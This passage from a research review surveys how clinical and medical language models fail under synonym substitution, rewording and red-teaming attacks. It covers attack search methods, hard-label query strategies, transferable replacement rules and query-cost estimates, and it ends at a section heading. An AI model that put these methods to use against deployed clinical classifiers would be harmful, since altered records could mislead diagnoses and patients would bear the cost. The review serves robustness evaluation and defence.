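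Some replacements are synonyms, such as "large intestine cancer" for "colorectal cancer". Others are different concepts of the same kind, such as a bladder cancer. Neither should change the correct label, because a case-control study is still a case-control study whichever cancer it is about. This avoids the dispute over meaning, but it works only when the label doesn't depend on the disease. For a diagnosis-coding model, replacing colorectal cancer with a bladder cancer would change the correct answer.

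Ming and colleagues' main test set replaces every term with a different concept and then adds random deletions, insertions and swaps, so failures on it can't be attributed to synonyms. The study does give a reason to expect some sensitivity to medical terms. The original model missed a randomised trial even though the text contained the word "randomized", and an analysis of its gradients suggested that it relied too heavily on words about the topic.

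*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) includes BioBERT and Clinical BERT in a test of sensitivity to wording, but it uses multiple-choice exam questions and doesn't fine-tune the models. Because these encoders weren't trained to choose an answer, their results can't show how a working clinical classifier would respond. The 2020 and 2021 figures therefore remain the main evidence on encoders, even though research on medical language models has largely moved to much larger systems.

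### Does medical pretraining help?

Evidence from Mondal suggests that models trained on millions of medical articles handle synonyms worse than general BERT does, even though their training text should have included "urticaria" and "hives" in similar contexts. This table uses the earlier accuracies to calculate the share of correct answers that each attack made wrong.

| Attack and text | BERT | BioBERT | Clinical BERT | RoBERTa |
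|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, tweets | 37% | 41% | 42% | 20% |
| BBAEG, tweets | 47% | 57% | 43% | 30% |
| TextFooler, case reports | 31% | 41% | 33% | 13% |
| BBAEG, case reports | 36% | 48% | 38% | 19% |

Mondal emphasises the gap between BioBERT and RoBERTa, and suggests that BioBERT is more sensitive to small changes because its pretraining text already contained the datasets' vocabulary. The paper does not test this explanation. RoBERTa is also a poor comparison because it differs from BioBERT in much more than medical pretraining. Its developers used more general text, longer passages and a different way of masking words during training, any of which could have made it more robust.

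BERT is the fairer comparison, since BioBERT is built on it. BioBERT was still more fragile in all four tests, but by only 4 to 12 points. Mondal gives one accuracy for each combination of model and attack, so it is unclear how much these gaps would vary with retraining. Clinical BERT was close to BERT in most tests and did slightly better in one.

The 2021 stress test seems to contradict this. General BERT lost 39.6% of its score on average, while BioBERT lost 34.4%, and Araujo and colleagues conclude that general models are more fragile on biomedical text. But two of their three tests use misspellings, and the results differ when the three are considered separately.

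| Change to medical terms | BERT's relative drop | BioBERT's relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | 49.6% | 38.8% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 37.7% | 33.3% |
| UMLS synonym | 31.5% | 31.2% |

Medical pretraining gave BioBERT a higher F1 score both before and after the synonym test, but synonyms lowered the two models' scores by practically the same proportion. The pretraining did help BioBERT with misspelled terms.

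The studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest, but the gap Mondal found between BERT and BioBERT is still unexplained. It may arise because Mondal's attacks search for the most damaging words for each model, while the stress test gives every model the same words. Two models could do equally well on a fixed list even if a search would find more weak spots in one of them. However, *Breaking BERT* also used a search, averaged its results over three training runs, and found BioBERT about as fragile as BERT, which is evidence against this being the full explanation. It changed only the words around medical names and tested a different task, so the gap could still come from changes to the names themselves or from Mondal's side-effect task.

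SciBERT was more fragile than BERT in *Breaking BERT* and in all of Mondal's comparisons. Unlike BioBERT, it was not built from BERT and has its own scientific vocabulary. *Breaking BERT* suggests that ordinary English replacements may therefore be less familiar to it. If so, how developers add medical knowledge matters as much as whether they do, but neither study separates the effect of the vocabulary from that of the rest of the training.

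Further training on hospital notes has mixed effects on robustness. Bio-ClinicalBERT is BioBERT trained further on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, and Moradi and Samwald found it the most robust of their four models on the two tasks with clinical sentences. Averaged over the four word-level attacks, it lost 2.5 points less than BioBERT on the implication task and 1.0 point less on the similarity task. It lost 3.1 points more than BioBERT on research questions, but 3.1 points less on treatment relations, which come from research abstracts. These results only partly fit the idea that a model is most robust on the kind of text it was trained on.

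Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that adding MIMIC-III notes to the pretraining made almost no difference to how much performance dropped under synonym substitution. For chemicals, the relative drop was 17% with the notes and 18% without them. For diseases, it was 58% with the notes and 57% without them. The test text came from published articles, so clinical notes were unlikely to help. Wang and colleagues did use discharge summaries, but Clinical BERT was the only text model they attacked. They left out the obvious comparison, a general BERT fine-tuned on the same summaries.

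## Can the same attack be run against a medical large language model?

Someone could run a synonym search against a medical large language model, but no published study appears to have done so on clinical text. The closest evidence comes from tests on film reviews and news articles, and from medical tests that change something other than synonyms. This evidence is easy to overinterpret because an attack can "transfer" to a new model in three ways.

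A note altered to fool BioBERT, for example by changing "hives" to "urticaria", might also fool a medical large language model. If it doesn't, the attacker could run the search for replacements again on the new model and perhaps find others that work. Even without an attacker, the model might sometimes change its answer when a doctor uses a different name for the same condition.

| Claim | Basic test | What else the test needs |
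|---|---|---|
| The altered texts transfer | Give the new model the texts that fooled the old one | A meaning check, and a comparison with equally many random synonym swaps |
| The search transfers | Run the search again on the new model | A meaning check, the clean accuracy and the number of queries |
| The sensitivity is shared | Give both models the same rewordings, written without a search | A meaning check, and repeats of the unchanged text to see how often the answer changes anyway |

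A model can resist every text made to fool BioBERT and still fail on texts made to fool the model itself. Alkaeed and colleagues tested rewordings on 16 language models but did not search for the most damaging ones, so their results are evidence only about shared sensitivity to rewording.

### Altered texts rarely fool a different kind of model

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, tested how well altered texts transfer among 63 models, the largest being encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. They attacked each model with PWWS and a genetic search, using synonyms from WordNet, and gave 500 of the altered texts that succeeded to the other models. The table shows how many of the news articles altered by PWWS the second model misclassified.

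| Model the attack targeted | LSTMs fooled | Convolutional networks fooled | BERT-type models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-type model | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Even between two models of the same type, more than half of the altered texts failed to transfer. The transfer rates may also include some articles that the second model would have misclassified without the attack. Transfer depended most on how a model splits text into units, such as whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and least on model depth.

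Researchers disagree about how well texts altered to fool BERT transfer to other models. Jin and colleagues found that they transferred better than texts made to fool less accurate models, while Yuan and colleagues concluded that they transferred slightly worse. The task may also matter, since Li and colleagues, who designed BERT-Attack, saw more transfer in entailment tasks than in classification.

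An attacker who cannot query the target model can improve the chance of success by developing the attack on several other models. Yuan and colleagues used six models to derive fixed replacement rules, such as changing "excellent" to "splendid" in a negative film review. The rules fooled BERT-type models on 33.0% of news articles without querying them, while PWWS had a success rate of 33.2% with about 178 queries per article. The rules work partly because two synonyms can appear with different labels in the training data. Clinical notes could contain similar patterns, but the study did not include medical text. Some of the rules also distort the meaning, as when "Nortel Networks" became "Nortel Web".

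Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TF-Attack*, tested whether texts altered to fool one model also fool another. They used BERT-Attack to alter film reviews until BERT misclassified them, which worked 91.0% of the time. The same reviews fooled LLaMA, an open large language model, only 8.7% of the time and ChatGPT 12.6% of the time. Reviews altered to fool LLaMA also transferred poorly, fooling BERT 16.6% of the time.

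This is probably because the models rely on different words. When the researchers masked one word at a time, masking certain words greatly changed BERT's confidence, while masking any word had a small and nearly equal effect on LLaMA's. Replacing the words that matter most to BERT may therefore leave LLaMA with many other words to rely on.

Their own attack, TF-Attack, transferred much better, with success rates of about 50% on LLaMA and 35% on ChatGPT for texts altered to fool BERT. But these rates don't measure sensitivity to synonyms, because TF-Attack also adds typos, deletes words, paraphrases sentences and inserts meaningless social-media handles. One of its altered reviews contains "crekation" and ends with "@kjdjq2". *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also claims strong transfer from GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to other models, but it uses a language model to choose how to change each text.

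No one appears to have published a test of whether clinical texts altered to fool an encoder also fool a medical large language model. The film-review results suggest that few would, but they come from older models. Replacing a medical term could also have a different effect from replacing a word like "excellent". If both models learned to depend on a standard term such as "myocardial infarction", an obscure synonym might fool both.

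### The search itself works on a larger model

Li, Chen and colleagues also ran existing attacks directly on LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, after fine-tuning it to classify text. Before the attack, it classified 96.95% of film reviews correctly. TextFooler succeeded on 83.3% of the reviews and changed 8.1% of the words. That success rate is close to the 85% TextFooler achieved against BERT in 2019, although the two studies may have used different limits. So although LLaMA resisted texts made to fool BERT, it had little protection against an attack run directly on it.

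Those successes don't prove that LLaMA fails on true synonyms, because many of the short reviews had probably changed meaning. The average sentence similarity between original and altered texts was 0.79 for the long film reviews and only 0.53 for a set of short ones.

The search was also slow. Li, Chen and colleagues found that TextFooler took an average of 1,034 seconds (about 17 minutes) per film review on LLaMA, compared with 32 seconds on BERT. The reviews in this collection average 215 words. At the same rate per word, a 2,500-word discharge summary would take 3.3 hours on the same equipment, and probably longer because each query would contain more text.

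### When the model answers in words

A fine-tuned LLaMA can give a probability for each label, which TextFooler needs. A medical language model may instead write "The rash is probably a reaction to the antibiotic," and the attacker then has to turn that sentence into a label. The attacker also needs a way to measure whether a replacement has brought the model closer to changing its answer.

One way is to ask the model to reply with a single letter, such as A for "side effect present" and B for "no side effect", and read the probabilities it gives to those two tokens. If z_A and z_B are the model's raw scores for the letters, the probability of A relative to B is

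P(A) = exp(z_A) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)]

This works only if the system reveals token scores. It can also mislead if the model normally reasons before it answers, because the letter it would give immediately may differ from the one it would give after reasoning.

Another way is to send the same text many times and count the answers, which is expensive. In the earlier metformin example, deleting "severe" lowered the probability of "side effect present" from 0.91 to 0.86. With m replies to each version, the standard error of the estimated difference is

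√[(0.91 × 0.09 + 0.86 × 0.14) / m]

The attack would need about 320 replies to each version for the 0.05 difference to be twice its standard error. Ranking the seven words in that sentence would take around 2,600 replies instead of eight. If the system always gives its most likely answer, repeating a query returns the same reply and can't be used to estimate the probability.

An attacker may see only the model's final label, which is called the hard-label setting. *LBA* (2026) describes a synonym attack for this setting that searches for the altered text that is most fluent and most similar to the original, within a fixed number of queries. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker on the target model's responses. On general-English entailment tasks, the trained attacker cut the target's accuracy to 2% within 20 queries. Training it presumably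 takes further queries, which a hospital or vendor might notice.

### Xian and colleagues replace wrong answers with other wrong answers

Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, ran a hard-label attack on medical language models. The attack takes a multiple-choice exam question that the model answers correctly and replaces a drug or disease in one of the wrong options with a different drug or disease, not a synonym. The patient's story, the question and the correct option stay the same.

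To choose the replacement, the attack measures how far each candidate is from the correct answer in an embedding space. If k is the correct answer, eⱼ a candidate and h their cosine distance, the probability of choosing eⱼ is

pⱼ = h(k, eⱼ)ⁿ / Σᵢ h(k, eᵢ)ⁿ

The exponent n controls how a candidate's distance from the correct answer affects its chance of being chosen. When n is 0, all candidates are equally likely. A negative n makes names close to the correct answer more likely, and a positive n makes distant ones more likely. If one candidate is at a distance of 0.2 and another at 0.8, setting n to −5 makes the closer one 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely to be chosen.

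The candidates came from lists of over 2,300 drug names and over 9,800 disease names. The questions came from MedQA and MedMCQA, two collections based on medical exams in the United States and India. The researchers tested eight models with one query per question and four of them with up to eight queries. The table shows results for MedQA questions about diseases, with n negative. The accuracies after the attack are calculated on the assumption that the success rate counts only questions the model first answered correctly.

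| Model | Medically tuned | Accuracy before | Success, one query | Accuracy after one query | Success, eight queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | No | 33.5% | 16.1% | 28.1% | 38.8% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | No | 34.5% | 20.0% | 27.6% | – |
| Flan-UL2 | No | 39.6% | 15.7% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 45.3% | 11.5% | 40.1% | – |
| MedAlpaca-7B | Yes | 49.8% | 12.5% | 43.6% | 30.3% |
| JSL-MedLlama-3-8B | Yes | 77.1% | 18.5% | 62.8% | – |
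| Llama2-Medtuned-13B | Yes | 39.8% | 23.1% | 30.6% | – |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | Yes | 44.1% | 21.5% | 34.6% | 35.1% |

The medically tuned models were about as easy to fool as the general ones, but the researchers did not compare each tuned model with its base model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of medical tuning. Larger general models tended to be harder to fool, but Palmyra-Med-20B was easier to fool than the much smaller MedAlpaca-7B.

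Choosing replacements by distance usually beat choosing them at random, though not always by much. On the same MedQA disease questions, eight random replacements succeeded against Palmyra-Med-20B 33.2% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the distance method. The researchers tuned n to raise the success rate, which may have exaggerated the distance method's advantage.

Several of these models score barely above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. If Flan-T5-xl knows some of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its score of 33.5% implies that it knows only about 11% of them and that two-thirds of its correct answers are lucky guesses. Changing an option could easily change a guess without revealing much about the model's medical knowledge. JSL-MedLlama-3-8B is a better test because, by the same calculation, only about a tenth of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

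Some of the new options may also be defensible answers. Xian and colleagues give the example of "diabetes" as a wrong option when the correct answer is "diabetes II". In another example, a woman who takes the antidepressant phenelzine develops a severe headache after a wine tasting, and the question asks what is most likely to be elevated. The correct answer is blood pressure, but the model chooses "parathyroid hormone", which the attack added as an option. She also has a significant vitamin D deficiency, which commonly raises parathyroid hormone. Blood pressure is still the better answer, but the added option makes the question harder.

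When n was positive, the attack often succeeded with the same few unfamiliar names, such as n-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar, and some rare chromosome disorders. These names recurred across all the models, so the replacements seem to transfer between models better than altered film reviews do. A synonym search has fewer such names to choose from, because each must still refer to the original drug or disease.

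### The explanation changes with the answer

Xian and colleagues also examined Shapley values, which estimate how much each token in the question contributed to the model's answer. Developers sometimes use them to check whether a model relied on sensible evidence.

In one example, a 73-year-old man has chest pain when he exerts himself, and the correct option, B, includes metoprolol and a statin. The attack changed only option C, a wrong option, by replacing "metoprolol" with "n-acetylglucosamine". The model, Flan-T5-large, then switched its answer from B to D. Doctors would probably not consider the change to C a good reason to switch.

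The Shapley values changed along with the answer, especially near the replaced drug, and the token with the highest value usually matched the option the model chose. Xian and colleagues call such explanations deceptive because they support a wrong answer as if it were correct. However, Shapley values are meant to show what influenced the model's answer, not whether the answer was right. The explanation could accurately describe a bad decision and still mislead a doctor who took it as medical justification.

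A synonym attack on this question might replace "metoprolol" with its brand name, "Lopressor". A model that treats both names as the same drug should give the same answer. Xian and colleagues' replacements instead test whether a model still chooses the correct answer when the other options change.

### Red-teaming tests mostly change more than words

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) used automated attackers to test large language models on medical questions. The attackers adjusted their approach after each reply, for up to five rounds. About 94% of the initially correct answers became wrong.

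That figure comes from attacks other than synonym substitution. The attackers could negate the correct answer, invert the question, add more wrong options, insert a distracting story, bait the model with misleading suggestions or add physiologically impossible details. Inverting the question, for example by asking which treatment is *not* suitable, caused errors 60% of the time on average. Inversion changes the question the model has to answer, so these errors don't show that the model depends on particular words.

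The closest test to rewording in Pan and colleagues' study was part of its work on bias. The attackers rewrote a patient's own account in one of seven styles or languages, including African American English, limited English, very polite or rude language, obscure slang, Chinese and Spanish. Across 415 scenarios, this turned an average of 23.9% of the models' answers into biased ones. The average combines all seven, so the effect of slang can't be separated from that of translation into Chinese.

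Changing the patient's emotional tone had almost the same effect (24.1%), as did changing the patient's social or demographic identity (24.0%). These three different changes may have similar effects because the models are unstable under almost any edit. To test this, researchers would have to repeat the unchanged prompts and count how often the answers differed.

Two other medical tests resemble a synonym search, but their edits can change a question's meaning. In *MedFuzz* (2024), a language model repeatedly edits an exam question, using the target's earlier reasoning to find changes that confuse it. The editing model is instructed to keep the correct answer the same, but it may add or change patient details. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual medical benchmark, includes word substitutions, but its instructions call for edits that "subtly alter semantics", so a model may change its answer because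 the meaning has changed.

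## Do medical large language models keep their answer when a term is swapped for a synonym?

Medical large language models usually keep their answer when a term is swapped for a synonym, but every model in the main tests changed its answer to some reworded questions. When researchers replaced generic drug names with brand names in exam questions, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average. In a broader test, small open models changed their answer for 7% to 17% of rewordings.

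These figures aren't comparable to attack success rates, because the researchers chose the new wording without searching for failures. A low rate in such a test can go with a high attack success rate. Suppose each rewording of a question has a probability q of changing the answer, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k rewordings changes it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each rewording has a 5% chance of changing a model's answer, and the rewordings are independent, at least one of 20 will change it 64% of the time. Real rewordings aren't independent, because a model may answer an easy question correctly however it is phrased but give inconsistent answers to a hard one. The calculation therefore tends to overstate the risk from repeated tries.

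### Brand names in place of generic names

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested medical synonyms directly in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. They replaced generic drug names, such as "ibuprofen", with brand names, such as "Advil", in questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, the exam collections that Xian and colleagues also used.

The researchers took 2,271 generic and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, a drug vocabulary. Replacing names automatically produced errors like those of a vocabulary-based attack. It put the brand name of a skin product where the patient had received the drug by vein, and it turned the combination "trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole" into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole". After several rounds of review, the researchers kept 525 generic-brand pairs, and two physicians removed questions that the swap had made ambiguous or inconsistent.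 This left 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. Exam questions rarely use brand names, so there were too few brand-to-generic swaps to report.

Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The table shows seven of them, with scores averaged over the two collections.

| Model | Generic names | Brand names | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | −6.9 |
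| Qwen2-7B | 61.3% | 54.4% | −6.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 76.6% | 72.8% | −3.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% | +4.1 |

Gemini 1 Pro's improvement suggests that chance could account for a few points in any one model's result, since 4 points is only about 29 questions. The fall across so many models is better evidence than any single result, although they all answered the same questions. Some of the commercial models' scores look odd. GPT-3.5 scored 97%, well above GPT-4o, yet Xian and colleagues measured only 45% for GPT-3.5 on MedQA questions about diseases.

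The change in accuracy can be much smaller than the share of answers that changed. If using brand names changed 7% of the answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 4 points, but at least 10% of the answers would have changed.

All 23 models date from June 2024 or earlier, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. *When helpfulness backfires* later used the same drug pairs, but it tested whether models comply with illogical requests and didn't repeat this experiment.

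### Memorised questions or unfamiliar names?

The larger models matched brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly, but apparently didn't always use this information when answering exam questions.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models memorised some of the questions during training. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for eight-token sequences from the questions. By this measure, 99.2% of the MedQA test set overlapped with Dolma, compared with 34.1% of the MedMCQA questions.

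When drug names were swapped, Llama-3-70B lost 11.5 points on MedMCQA but only 2.4 on MedQA. If memorisation explained the errors, one would expect the larger drop on MedQA, where the overlap was greater. Gallifant and colleagues still think the overlap probably explains the difference, which is possible if a model can recognise a memorised question after one name has changed. The drug name may also matter more in MedMCQA because many of its questions are only a sentence or two, while MedQA questions are usually long patient stories.

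A model trained only on Dolma lost 3 points on MedMCQA and none on MedQA after the synonym swap. It had answered only 31% of the MedQA questions correctly, and guessing would give 25%, so its score had little room to fall.

Brand names may be less familiar to models. In Dolma, the median generic name appeared 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Even if a model learns that two names refer to the same drug, text containing the brand name could teach it much less about how doctors use the drug.

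The best evidence for memorisation comes from versions of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on biomedical data. When brand names replaced generic drug names, two of them fell from 80% to 66% and from 85% to 70%, while the original model fell from 60% to 53%. Because the fine-tuned models lost about twice as many points, part of their advantage may have come from training on very similar questions. But they still scored well above the original model with brand names, so the fine-tuning probably taught them some medicine too.

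### Ten versions of the same question

Alkaeed and colleagues tested many more kinds of rewording, with about nine accepted versions of each exam question. They used 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, seven of them general and nine medically tuned. They took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, so the same prompt always produced the same answer and any change came from the wording.

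Their first measure, meaning-preserving variation sensitivity (MVS), is the share of rewordings that change the answer. If V(p) is the set of accepted rewordings of question p, and M(p) is the model's answer, then

MVS(p) = [number of p′ in V(p) with M(p′) ≠ M(p)] / |V(p)|

The second, worst-case instability (WCI), shows whether any rewording changes the answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Let s be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Then

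WCI(p) = max s − min s

where the maximum and minimum cover the original question and all its rewordings.

Suppose a model correctly answers B to the original question and seven of nine rewordings, but answers C to the other two. Its MVS is 2/9, or 0.22, and its WCI is 1. If it had instead answered C to the original and the same seven rewordings, and D to the other two, the MVS would still be 0.22, but the WCI would be 0 because all the answers would be wrong.

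The table shows the lowest and highest values among the 16 models, averaged over the questions in each collection.

| Measure | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that changed the answer (MVS) | 7% to 16% | 7% to 17% |
| Questions with both right and wrong answers (WCI) | 18% to 34% | 15% to 37% |

LLaMA3.1-8B's answer changes on DiagnosisQA seem to cluster in particular questions. The model changed its answer for 7% of rewordings. If those changes had been independent, about 47% of the questions would have had at least one, but only 20% had both right and wrong answers. The 20% excludes any questions where the model only switched between wrong answers, but it answered 80% of the original questions correctly, so few questions could have been like this.

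A low worst-case instability (WCI) can also mean that a model is consistently wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B has the lowest WCI on MedQA, 15%, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly. Despite its name, WCI covers only about nine rewordings, none of them chosen because they caused errors. A search through thousands of rewordings would probably find more failures.

A hospital could not rely on low confidence scores to identify the questions where a model's answer depends on wording. Models often changed their answers while their confidence stayed about the same, and Mistral-7B had an average confidence of 91% on MedQA but an accuracy of 38%.

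The main results also come from compressed versions of the models, which store each parameter in 4 bits to save memory. Alkaeed and colleagues found that compression usually had little effect, with some exceptions. LLaMA3.1-8B, for example, changed its answer for 7% of DiagnosisQA rewordings when compressed and 3% at full precision, and its WCI was 20% when compressed and 12% at full precision.

### Changing terms and changing sentences

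Four of the ten types of rewording mainly change terms. They deal with abbreviations or swap clinical and lay language. The other six change things like word order, format or how the question is asked.

Models handled both abbreviating terms and expanding abbreviations relatively well, and changing active voice to passive had little effect. Replacing clinical language with lay language was much more disruptive, especially on MedQA. Reframing the question was consistently among the most disruptive changes. A model that treats "MI" and "myocardial infarction" alike may therefore still respond differently to a patient's description of the same illness.

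The amount of changed text may explain part of this pattern. Expanding an abbreviation can change a single phrase, while putting a patient's history into lay language may reword most of the findings. Researchers would need to compare rewordings that alter the same number of words to separate the effect of the kind of change from the effect of its size.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, whose author also led the study of the 16 models, compares term swaps with syntactic changes on 100 MedMCQA samples. GPT-3.5's "response rate" fell from 99.2% to 96.1% with term swaps and to 94.2% with syntactic changes. The other four models showed similar drops.

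This is weak evidence about synonyms. The response rate counts valid responses, and a valid response may be incorrect. Some replacements are also doubtful. "Pyrexia" is a proper synonym for "fever", but the method also replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope". The procedure for changing syntax replaces terms too, so the synonym and syntax conditions overlap.

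### Medical tuning does not reliably help

Alkaeed and colleagues compared seven medically tuned models with general models of the same family and size. The table shows the four largest pairs, with the general model's result before the arrow and the medical model's after it.

| General → medical model | MVS, DiagnosisQA | MVS, MedQA | WCI, DiagnosisQA | WCI, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → MedQwen2.5-7B | 11% → 10% | 7% → 13% | 30% → 30% | 18% → 32% |
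| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B-Biomedical | 10% → 9% | 12% → 15% | 28% → 18% | 32% → 37% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B → MedLLaMA3-8B | 7% → 9% | 12% → 16% | 20% → 24% | 26% → 29% |
| Mistral-7B → BioMistral-7B | 16% → 14% | 15% → 14% | 28% → 34% | 27% → 28% |

Only one of the 14 MVS comparisons was statistically significant. On MedQA, MedQwen2.5-7B changed its answers more often than Qwen2.5-7B (p = 0.024). One such result in 14 could easily arise by chance, and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

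On MedQA, the medical model was less stable in six of the seven pairs, but the average difference was only about 2.5 percentage points. On DiagnosisQA, it was more stable in four pairs and less stable in three. The pairs are also imperfect tests of tuning. Judging by their names, MedLLaMA3 and its partner come from different Llama releases. The two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models had identical accuracies on both collections, so tuning may barely have changed that model.

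Better medical knowledge did not guarantee stable answers. Qwen3-8B-Biomedical answered 72% of the original MedQA questions correctly, compared with 56% for Qwen3-8B, but changed its answers slightly more often. In the brand-name test, the fine-tuned Llama models similarly scored higher but lost more accuracy.

### New documents and other languages

Exam questions are a poor test if models have seen them in training. Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026), in *BioPulse-QA*, reduced this risk by asking about drug labels, trial reports and clinical guidelines published from January 2024 onwards. They gave four models the relevant text to answer from and scored the answers with relaxed F1, which compares the words in each answer with those in a reference answer.

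On a subset of the questions, paraphrasing had the following effects, expressed as a percentage of the original score.

| Model | Drug labels | Clinical trials | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.4% | 0% | +2.6% |
| o1 | −9.3% | +11.9% | −1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.1% | +16.3% | +23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.6% | −14.0% | −8.3% |

Scores rose in seven cases, fell in four and stayed the same in one, and the average change was close to zero. Reporting only the average would hide the models' sensitivity to wording.

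The largest changes may partly reflect the choice of questions. Gemini's score on guidelines rose from 0.65 to 0.80 after paraphrasing, but it scored about 0.85 on the unaltered guideline questions in a different subset. A model can also lose points for using a synonym in its answer, such as "high blood pressure" when the reference answer is "hypertension". Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this problem for similar cases. They also wrote questions with abbreviations, such as "BP" for "blood pressure", but don't report separate results for them.

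Typos did not change any of the four models' scores on drug labels, and overall they had less effect than paraphrasing. In the earlier tests of encoder models on drug and disease names, however, misspellings reduced performance more than synonyms did.

*CLINIC*, which covers 15 languages and 13 models, measures consistency but doesn't test synonyms. The researchers add a risk factor to a medical question and then negate it, for example by mentioning a family history of heart disease and then ruling it out. A consistent model should answer as if the risk factor had never appeared. The score is the similarity between the model's answers with and without the addition.

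GPT-4o-mini had a similarity score of 0.78 in widely used languages such as English and Spanish, and 0.74 in languages with less training text, such as Hausa and Nepali. UltraMedical, a medically tuned model, scored 0.73 and 0.62. These scores don't measure the share of answers that stayed the same, and they can miss a reversed conclusion. They suggest that results from English may not hold in other languages, but none of these studies tested synonym swaps separately in those languages.

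### Reading a drug's class from its name

Under an international naming system, generic names for drugs of the same class usually share a word part, such as "-cillin" for penicillin antibiotics or "-olol" for beta blockers. A model can therefore infer from the ending of "metoprolol" that the drug is a beta blocker. Brand names such as "Lopressor" often lack this clue, so the model must have learned what the name refers to.

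Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this kind of inference with invented drugs. They joined real endings to meaningless stems to make names such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models to choose a definition for each. Models often chose the definition that fitted the ending, even when "non-existent drug" was an option. They chose that definition much less often when the whole word was meaningless.

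The researchers then measured how much a model relies on each part of a real name. They compared the probability of the correct definition under four conditions: the real name (RR), a meaningless stem with the real ending (NR), the real stem with a meaningless ending (RN) and a completely meaningless name (NN). The affix score is

(p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

The stem score uses p_RN instead of p_NR. The holistic score is the part of the effect that appears only when the correct stem and ending occur together, and the three scores add up to 1.

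As an invented example, suppose the probabilities for a drug are 0.90, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.10, in the order above. The affix score is 0.65/0.80, or 0.81, the stem score is 0.13 and the holistic score is 0.06. Most of what looks like knowledge of this drug therefore comes from its ending. Mo and colleagues average each score over ten meaningless variants.

They applied the test to 653 drugs. The table shows the main results for the multiple-choice task.

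| Model | Mainly the ending | Mainly the whole name | No reliable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 18% | 18% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 24% | 38% |
| Meditron3-7B (medically tuned) | 31% | 23% | 37% |

"No reliable signal" means the model responded to the real name much as it did to a meaningless one. Meditron3-7B is a medically tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the tuning barely changed the distribution on this task. When the researchers asked open questions instead, Meditron3-7B often treated even completely meaningless words as real medicines.

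According to *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an account by OLMo's developer, Ai2, the model relied more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rarer in its training data. In the paper, this relationship was statistically significant for the multiple-choice task but not for open questions.

The shortcut could explain part of the drop with brand names, because replacing "metoprolol" with "Lopressor" removes the clue. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* gives some indirect support. On names outside the training vocabulary, the odds of a correct answer were lower for brand names than for generic names, about half as high for one encoder model and about a third as high for another, after adjusting for length. But brand names are also rarer in training text, which could produce the same result.

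None of these studies tested the explanation directly. If it is right, accuracy should fall most for drugs with high affix scores, even among brand names that are equally common in the training data. It would also apply only to drugs named this way, so it would not explain why lay descriptions of symptoms change a model's answers.

Relying on the ending can cause errors with generic names too. OLMo gave antazoline, an antihistamine, the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant with the same ending. Brand names without that ending might have prevented the confusion.

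### Larger and newer models

None of these studies tested synonym swaps on a frontier model released in 2026. Mo and colleagues gave invented drug names to Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini, the newest commercial models they tested. In the multiple-choice task, larger models, including the Gemini models, were more likely than small ones to infer a drug's class from the ending of its name. Asking models to reason step by step generally made them more cautious about invented drugs.

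The older results don't show a simple trend with model size that could be used to predict how other models would perform. In the brand-name test, the larger Qwen2 model lost less accuracy than the smaller one, but the larger Llama-3 model lost slightly more. Alkaeed and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion parameters and had the models answer without reasoning first. They plan to test frontier models and models that reason before answering.

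## Does adversarial training protect clinical models?

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked texts as well as clean ones. In the broadest medical study, which used sentences and other short texts, it restored about two-thirds of the performance lost to attacks. On discharge summaries it made little difference, and in one test the result was slightly worse.

### Three ways to train on attacks

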